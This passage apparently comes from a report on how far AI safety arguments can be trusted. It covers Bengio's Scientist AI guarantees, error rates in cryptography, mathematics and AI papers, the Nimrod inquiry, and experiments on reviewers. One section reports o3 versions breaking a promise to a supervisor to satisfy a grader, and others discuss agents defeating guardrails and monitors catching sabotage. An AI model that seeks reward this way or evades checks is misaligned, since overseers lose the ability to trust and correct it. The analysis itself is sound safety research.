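Accidental correlations can be strong, though. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. It could not spread if no action displayed it at the start. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its outputs, so it is only an analogy for training on fixed records. But it shows that the lack of a direct reward is not enough to keep a trait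 rare. Anyone arguing that a trait will stay rare also has to show that it is nearly uncorrelated with what the training selects.

### Premises and proposed experiments

The premises differ a good deal in how well anyone could check them.

| Premise | Status | Grounds or test |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad · R_shell | Proved | A few lines of algebra |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved | Follows from the definitions |
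| The predictor separates facts from claims | Testable | Pairs of questions that differ only in form |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Judged, though tests could refute it | Harm takes many coordinated errors |
| Training does not make them much more common | Judged, partly testable | No training signal favours them |
| The ideal posterior recognises the relevant hazards | Judged | Depends on the data and the prior |

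The last premise is that the ideal guarded system, whose predictor matches the posterior exactly, stays within the limit. Bengio and colleagues list this as a separate assumption because even a perfect copy of the posterior, the target of training, could cause harm through many small releases. If log-odds add up, 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01 raise them by almost 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, they also use this assumption to give a simpler result: as the predictor approaches the posterior, the system becomes as safe as the ideal one. The main theorem covers the imperfect predictors that exist before training gets that far.

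The argument does not cover ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse an honest predictor, queries designed to mislead the predictor, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor.

Bengio and colleagues propose several experiments. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starts and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a small R_shell. Finding none would be weak evidence for one, because even a million random samples from a band with no dangerous predictor would only put a 95% upper bound of about three in a million on the dangerous share, far above 10⁻⁹. Researchers could also test whether quantities available to the training algorithm, such as gradient sizes, predict which of several equally accurate predictors show a stand-in for dangerous behaviour. If they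 do, C_bad may be large. Finally, researchers could ask a predictor the same question in different words or languages to check whether it uses "true" in the same sense each time.

LawZero does not appear to have published results from any of these tests by early December 2026. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first versions would be rough systems for which "probably the math doesn't apply". One proposed test starts from an existing language model and trains it further with the new objective. This test could show whether the method improves honesty, but the model has already learned to imitate people, so the training would not begin from the starting point the theorem assumes.

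### The Bayesian harm bound

An earlier theorem, from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, concerns how a guardrail should allow for uncertainty about the world. It assumes a set of different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which, so the safe course is to rely on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of harm |
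|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

The guardrail goes through the theories in order, starting with the most likely. It keeps a theory if that theory's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more likely ones. With α = 0.2, it keeps A and B but drops C, because C's weight of 10% is less than a fifth of the combined 100%. Its estimate of the harm is then 5%. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 40%.

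Under the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail's estimate is never below the true chance of harm. This holds because the true theory tends to predict the data well. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its starting value, so the guardrail never drops it.

A test on a simulated slot machine with ten arms showed that caution can reduce earnings. The machine exploded if a payout was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee required an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but kept earnings very low. When α was close to 1, the machine exploded often.

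Realistic theories would make this much worse. The 2026 paper suggests a prior that favours short descriptions, under which a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A guardrail with an α that small would keep almost any theory the data had not ruled out. It would probably block everything, which would leave the guarantee correct but of little use.

The theorem also requires the true theory to be among those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the 2024 paper, argues that for a system used in open-ended settings, checking this condition means checking that the system's whole picture of the world is adequate. The note calls that "a restatement of the safety problem".

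If the true theory is missing, Bayesian learning typically settles on the theory closest to it overall, which may be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a routine event happens on half of all days and an accident on one day in 10,000. One theory is right about the routine event but gives the accident a daily probability of one in a million. Another is right about the accident but gives the routine event a probability of 60%. By the usual measure of closeness, the second theory is more than 50 times as far from the truth. The system therefore settles on the first theory and underestimates the accident's probability a hundredfold.

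The objection is right about general-purpose systems but too strong for narrow ones. A company that wants to forecast one kind of industrial accident can test the forecasts against records it held back, without a complete theory of the world.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead measure danger by the ideal posterior's own estimate of harm, so the main theorem doesn't refer to actual harm. If the posterior misses a hazard, a predictor that copies it perfectly still counts as safe. They still require at least one of the models considered to be correct, on the grounds that language and code can express every known scientific theory. That makes it likely that a correct theory is included, but it doesn't show that the theory has enough weight to affect the guardrail's estimate.

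A correct theory can also have a rival that fits all the data. "Harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" predict the same observations as long as the records are accurate, but after one false record the data fit the second better. The 2024 paper recommends keeping both theories while both fit and treating any tampering with the records as a harm in itself. The problem is close to ARC's problem of the diamond and the cameras, which Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved. They require the predictor to explain its conclusions in ordinary language, but Bengio said in the 2025 talk that he "can't completely rule out" a drift in what those words mean to the system.

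### Other critics and LawZero's replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a predictor which never acts would be a poor scientist, because nobody can learn cause and effect from observations alone. For example, if people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to buy it, and an experiment is the obvious way to find out which.

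Bengio and colleagues reply that other parts of the system can run experiments and feed the results in as new records. The training data would also include experiments that people have already done. This answers most of the objection as long as somebody chooses informative experiments. Bengio and colleagues accept the remaining disadvantage because training the predictor on its own interactions with the world would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

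The same critic worries that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe how to build an AI agent to do it. LawZero's answer is that the guardrail would withhold the description if the predictor assigned too high a probability to its causing harm. The guardrail's success again depends on whether the posterior gives enough weight to the hazard.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that no theorem about training can stop someone from turning a harmless predictor into an agent. LawZero now plans to turn its own predictor into an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could choose actions by using the predictor to identify which ones would probably achieve a user's goal without causing harm.

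This tests the guardrail in a new way. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that considers 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and if those also look the most effective, it will choose one. Bengio agrees that a guardrail facing a fully adversarial agent is "hopeless". The proposed solution is to use one network as both agent and guardrail, and to keep training from pushing the agent toward actions the guardrail is uncertain about. That may work, but the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, and the errors that matter most are those where the guardrail is confident but wrong.

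### Does training on outcomes produce reward-seeking?

Giving up so much is justified only if the alternative is dangerous. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training models to please people teaches them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, and that this leads to goals nobody intended. The best evidence is for a related tendency, in which a model learns to satisfy whatever scores its work.

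In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They made two copies of each version and trained one copy on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

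| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions also sided with the grader more often overall. Their choices between other authorities changed little, so the models did not simply become more willing to believe documents. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

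These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* expected safety training to make a model favour the leadership's wishes, and noted that some of the invented wishes, such as a strict policy on quotation marks, were odd. Højmark and colleagues had already partly answered this by arguing that a model that seeks reward also does well in safety training, which therefore may not remove the tendency.

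The best evidence on the other side comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026). In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas they had trained on. The gains persisted when people tried to undo them with adversarial prompts. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always damages a model's aims, but the same point applies here, because a model that had learned what graders like might also score well.

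Theory gives some support to LawZero's concern. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, but calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

The premise is therefore plausible, and it is well supported for one model that had no safety training. It gives a reason to look for alternatives to training on outcomes. But it doesn't show that the Scientist AI would avoid the problem, because nobody has trained one and tested it.

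### The five parts of the argument

Koblitz and Menezes divide a security proof into parts, and the Scientist AI argument is stronger on some of these than on others. Its system description is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They suggest a way to separate what the predictor learns about the past from its forecasts of the future, but say they have not yet checked whether this method meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

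The definitions are better than those in most AI safety arguments. Here, "dangerous" has a precise meaning once the designer has chosen an event and a limit, whereas Google DeepMind's scheming case left "severe harm" undefined. Choosing the event is still hard, and Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

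The Scientist AI argument deserves most credit for making its assumptions explicit. The paper numbers its requirements, states what the theorem leaves out and describes evidence that would prove it wrong. A critic can therefore start from the listed assumptions, whereas mathematicians took decades to find the hidden lemma in Cauchy's proof.

The proof of the main theorem is correct. The example of the moving number has a small error. As printed, a higher forecast of a rightward step makes that step less likely, when it should make it more likely. The symmetry argument works either way.

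Readers are most likely to go wrong when interpreting the argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". In the same announcement, LawZero reports "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", which nobody has tested. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that harmful behaviour would be "astronomically unlikely", and that adding noise during training would help secure the guarantee. The paper published about two months later lists noise as future work and says its effect on C_bad still needs study. It also states that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet give a probability for any real system.

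## How often published arguments turn out to be wrong

The Scientist AI theorem does not provide a usable number, but the failure rate of comparable arguments is a rough guide. Researchers have counted failures among cryptosystems, mathematical proofs and AI papers. There is much less evidence on safety cases, mainly a small survey and an inquiry into one accident.

### Submissions to the post-quantum competition

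In 2017 NIST published 69 proposals for encryption and signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of them researchers had publicly broken by November 2023. A proposal counted as broken if an attack on its smallest keys clearly took less computation than searching for an AES-128 key, which takes about 2¹⁴³ operations by NIST's estimate. If it was unclear how much computation an attack took, Bernstein counted the proposal as safe.

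| Group | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for the second round | 10 of 28 | 36% |
| Of those 48, not chosen | 2 of 20 | 10% |

NIST's choices did worse than the proposals it did not choose. A random choice of 28 from the 48 would do this badly less than 1% of the time if the breaks were independent, but they were not. One paper broke four related schemes and one attack broke another two, so the ten failures among NIST's choices came from only six lines of attack. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its choices attracted more attackers.

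Classic McEliece may now belong on the list. By Saarinen's 2026 estimates, breaking it at the key sizes in the 2017 proposal would take about 2¹³⁷ operations, which is below the AES-128 threshold. If those estimates hold, the totals rise to 34 of 69, 13 of 48 and 11 of 28. HAWK, the signature scheme that an Anthropic researcher attacked with an AI model's help, entered a later competition. According to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine NIST kept in May 2026.

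The count leaves out unpublished attacks and all software bugs, although the cr.yp.to blog (2026) describes such bugs as a frequent cause of security failures. It also combines different kinds of failure. SIKE's designers relied on a false assumption about a hard problem. HILA5's designers claimed it was secure against attackers who can request decryptions, but an attack broke it with fewer than 6,000 such requests.

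Even so, this is probably the best comparison for a new AI design. Experts proposed each scheme with written arguments before it had an operating record, and Bernstein counted the successes as well as the failures. The main difference is that many skilled people tried to break these schemes, so flaws in AI safety arguments may take longer to find.

### Mathematical proofs

As in cryptography, a wrong proof doesn't always mean a false theorem. Published corrections are a poor guide to how common wrong proofs or false theorems are. Plus Magazine reports that referees often don't check every line of a proof but try to convince themselves that its methods are strong enough to give the result. Corrections appear in later issues of a journal, where people outside the specialty may never see them.

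*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) contains the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals, rewritten in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. AI models then audited the results. In seven of the papers (14%), the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem states that a certain positive number is at most a multiple of log ℓ. If ℓ is 1, log ℓ is zero and the inequality fails, so the theorem needs the condition that ℓ is at least 2.

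These are hidden lemmas, and adding them repairs the theorems. By October 2026, people had submitted machine-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements. The sample favours theorems that are easy to state. The audit didn't check the original proofs for errors, but it found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements that Browning and colleagues had written and reviewed themselves.

Retractions give a much lower figure. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three were retracted within weeks because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code. They make up 0.4% of the release, but few people can have read most of the papers by the time of the retractions.

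In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an AI system to check tens of thousands of papers and reports error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. These figures deserve little weight. Rivin gives the rate for category theory as 6.1% in some places and zero in others, and doesn't report how often the flagged errors were real. The system found fault with seven papers by Euler, but its own answer was also wrong for four of them.

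### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians worked for decades to prove that their list of these building blocks was complete, and the proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

Dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, produced a machine-checked version of the published proof in 24 days, and the company released it in October 2026. Most of the errors they found in the published proof were minor, such as typing mistakes, errors in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the team also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published arguments.

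The most serious error was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that no group is missing from the list of finite simple groups. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem is true but the proof depended on a false assertion. One counterexample to that assertion is PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap.

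Mathematicians had found a larger gap earlier. They announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one part of the proof was missing until a 1,221-page work supplied it in 2004.

Thirty-four problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. If each was in a different article, they affected about 7% of the articles. Unlike the other counts, this one comes from checking every step of a complete argument. But it is a single argument, and experts had been revising it for decades. Checking by computer also can't establish whether the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. Xena notes that Axiom's statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and describes the successful proof as the strongest evidence that those definitions are right.

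The list of groups was correct despite the flawed proof. Mathematicians had used the list for decades, and a missing group would probably have caused contradictions elsewhere, so they had evidence for the list apart from the proof. There is no such independent evidence for the conclusion of a safety argument about an untried AI design.

### AI papers

AI papers seem to contain more errors than mathematics papers, although the counts are not directly comparable. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas.

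Most of the mistakes were minor, but 24% of papers at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% at TMLR had at least one potentially substantive mistake, such as an invalid proof or a wrong formula in a main result. A proof in one ICLR paper concluded that two graphs with the same final summary must have the same end nodes, but the equal summaries showed only that the nodes carried the same collection of values.

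Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If these rates applied to all 2,500 papers, the average would be about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This correction is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

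A count like this means little without such tests. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that one model found "clear errors" in almost every article it read, and that the number depended far more on the choice of model than on the choice of journal.

Machine checkers may also miss the errors that matter most in safety arguments, such as hidden lemmas, which are omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Several AI systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information.

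### Safety cases

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety cases, one for a nuclear waste repository in Switzerland and two concerning European air traffic. They found faulty reasoning in the cases and sorted the fallacies into types, including circular arguments, unsupported assertions and the omission of important evidence. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such arguments are wrong.

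The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, failed. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the years before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that it left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk.

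Because inquiries follow accidents, we can't use the Nimrod case to estimate how many safety cases are this bad. It does show how a team's confidence in a system can undermine the argument meant to test it. The Nimrod team was confident because of a long operating record, but good test results or commercial pressure to release could make the developer of a new AI design just as confident.

### Adding the chance of error to the risk

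When someone calculates a very small risk, the chance that their argument is wrong may be much larger than the risk itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the total risk as

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it is not. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, and it is the only number the argument provides.

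Suppose a developer argues that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million. You think there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would be 10% if it were. The total is then

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00000095 + 0.005,

or about 0.5%. This is 5,000 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of error. Lowering the claimed risk to one in a billion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of error would halve it.

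Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of error by dividing an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations. If these have a 99%, 97% and 99% chance of being good enough, the probability that the argument is sound is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance of error in the example.

Models can fail even when experts take great care. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

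Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. A safety report for a particle accelerator in New York put the yearly risk of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth below two in a billion. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is plausible, which would raise the chance of an error to about 3%. Machine checking largely removes this problem for proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted by MIRI, points out that a long machine-checked proof is as reliable as a short one if the underlying logic is consistent.

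Errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They are right about the average, though correcting a particular error may still lower the estimate. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the accelerator argument, which relied on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions. If such collisions destroyed planets, only people on planets that had escaped would be alive to make the argument. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

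### Where the 10% could come from

Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to give P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is unsound. The error counts don't provide that value, because most of them record mistakes but not whether any harm followed.

It also depends on what "unsound" means. Nearly all AI papers are unsound if the word covers every mistake, but most of those mistakes are harmless, so P(X|¬A) should be low. Counting only mistakes that undermine the conclusion makes fewer arguments unsound, and P(X|¬A) should then be higher. The same definition has to apply to both numbers in the formula. Combining the 14% from the theorems in the *Annals* with a 10% risk of catastrophe would greatly exaggerate the danger, because those theorems were repaired by adding small conditions.

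The most direct approach is to estimate how risky the system would seem if nobody had made the argument. If a developer argues that a monitor would catch any sabotage by its AI model, you might estimate a 20% chance that the model attempts serious sabotage during its use, and a 50% chance that no other safeguard stops it if the monitor fails. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of serious sabotage that nothing stops if the monitor fails. This at least makes the disagreement more specific, since a critic can say which estimate is wrong and why.

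The estimates still rest on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is unavoidable, and compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to draw on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. The table shows how the total in the example changes with the two uncertain numbers.

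| Risk if the argument is unsound | Total with a 5% chance of error | Total with a 0.5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.0006% |

Even the lowest total is six times the developer's claim of one in a million. The totals also differ by a factor of more than 800, so the formula is more useful for showing that the claim is too confident than for finding a number to replace it.

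### Calculating confidence in a safety case

Some safety researchers have tried to calculate how confident people should be in a safety case. An analyst typically assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the numbers into a score for the main claim. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 such methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Most used Bayesian networks or related ways of weighing evidence. A Bayesian network combines probabilities along a diagram of causes and effects.

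The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with examples that gave reasonable-looking answers. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could give implausible results. They concluded that nobody should rely on these scores to approve a critical system until researchers have tested the methods properly.

Two simple rules for combining confidence scores show how this can happen. Suppose a safety case gives 99% confidence that nine of ten hazards are under control and has no evidence about the tenth. Averaging the scores, with the tenth counted as zero, gives 89%, even though the tenth hazard could destroy the system. Multiplying them gives zero, but a thorough case with 100 hazards at 99% each would then get only 37%, so a developer could raise the score by leaving hazards out. Neither rule accounts for hazards missing from the list.

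This criticism applies to anyone who gets P(A) by scoring the parts of a safety case and then treats the result as a measurement. Ord and colleagues' formula still holds, because it follows from the basic rules of probability.

The formula also gives the reliability an argument would need to meet a risk target. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective allows a yearly risk of 10⁻⁷. If the risk given an unsound argument is 10%, the chance that the argument is unsound has to be below one in a million. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and they regard retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. Even an error rate of 0.1% is 1,000 times too high for a safety case to meet the objective by argument alone.

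## Experiments on whether reviewers notice bad arguments

Reviewing an argument makes an undetected flaw less likely. How much less depends on how many flaws reviewers catch and how often they object to sound work. Researchers have studied this by asking people or AI models to judge an argument, usually a short proof, research proposal or philosophical argument.

### Mathematicians reading short proofs

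In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, even though elementary proofs ought to be among the easiest arguments to judge. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

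Inglis and colleagues then showed the people who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds. If they had just overlooked a flaw, pointing it out should have persuaded them, so they were probably applying a different standard. For example, if a proof swaps the order of two limits without saying why this is allowed, one reader may consider that a routine detail and another a fatal gap. The experiment used only one argument, so it can't show how often mathematicians disagree like this.

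Mathematicians may disagree less about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who largely agreed about those that used standard methods. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and they knew that their colleagues might see these differently. Safety arguments for new AI designs combine theorems, test results and analogies, so they are more like the two disputed arguments.

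A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which 13 undergraduate mathematics students read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two gave a legitimate mathematical reason. Professional mathematicians do better. They tend to notice false statements and usually reject an argument that proves the converse of its claim. For example, a safety argument would prove the converse if it claimed that every system that passes a test is safe, but showed only that every safe system passes.

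Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of first-year students and research mathematicians as they judged proofs. The students spent more of their time on surface features, while the mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, as if checking whether one followed from the other. Comparing consecutive lines is a good way to find a bad step, but it may not reveal that a theorem on page 3 has a condition that the authors violate on page 20, which is roughly what went wrong with OCB2.

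Reviewers may not know how they read. Weber interviewed eight mathematicians, many of whom said that they skim a proof for its structure before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock found no evidence of this when they tracked readers' eye movements. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, told readers either to check a proof or to understand it, and found almost no difference in their eye movements. These results suggest that telling reviewers to look for errors may not change much, although eye movements do not show what a reader is thinking.

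### TASTE and the 77% figure

People who judge proposals for AI safety research have to predict whether a method will work before anyone has tried it, as reviewers of a safety argument often do. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can tell which of two such proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Nobody knows which proposals are really better, so Baig and colleagues used researchers' opinions as the answers:

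1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers scored each proposal.
3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and both members revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues looked for two proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

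Baig and colleagues also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 comparisons. To check how reliable the answers were, they compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. The table gives the agreement rates for proposals that answered the same question, before Baig and colleagues required a two-point gap. Random guessing would give 50%.

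| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Without any filtering, experienced researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion alone did not improve this. Agreement was clearly above chance only for researchers who were still strongly confident after talking to a colleague, and they accounted for 65 of the 353 comparisons.

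Agreement was 77% across the 92 final comparisons, and Baig and colleagues use this figure as their estimate of human performance. Even though one researcher had found these comparisons the clearest, other researchers preferred the other proposal almost a quarter of the time. The estimate may be slightly low, because it often combines scores from two people who use the five-point scale differently.

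Agreement is also different from accuracy. If one proposal is better, and two researchers each independently identify it with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% would then mean each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. If the researchers share some mistaken beliefs, they will agree more often than equally accurate researchers who judge independently.

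Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know the relevant earlier work. More time would probably fix those problems. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and another 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading would not resolve these disagreements, and the case for a new design may depend heavily on how future systems will behave.

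### How the models did on TASTE

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answers 60% of the time. The others scored within the range that Baig and colleagues would expect from guessing. Because there were only 92 comparisons, the best of 19 models guessing at random would often reach about 60% too. But Fable 5's result is probably not just luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer.

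The models had some biases that a human reviewer could easily avoid. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they could test this on only 18 comparisons.

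A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, since people reviewing a real safety case would have days or weeks. The models may also have been at a disadvantage because Opus 4.6 had already filtered out proposals it rated as weak, and the remaining differences may be hard for similar models to detect.

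Models do much better when they can try their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the models used the results to plan the next ones. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power, although the estimate is uncertain (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37). A reviewer of an untried design has no such results, so TASTE is probably the better guide to how well models would review one.

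### Rating objections to informal arguments

A reviewer of a safety case also has to decide whether an objection is any good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains short texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory, along with objections to them. Experts rated each objection from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central it was to the text and how strongly it counted against the text.

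One text contains an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection, that the first premise already contains a moral claim, is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated this objection between 0 and 0.05 overall, but Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the second premise implicitly makes the moral claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this objection between 0.95 and 1.

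To measure agreement, four people independently rated the same 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours. Before the discussion, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards the difference was 0.06 to 0.07, and only three large disagreements remained. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. The raters' differences are somewhat understated because their own ratings contributed to the average.

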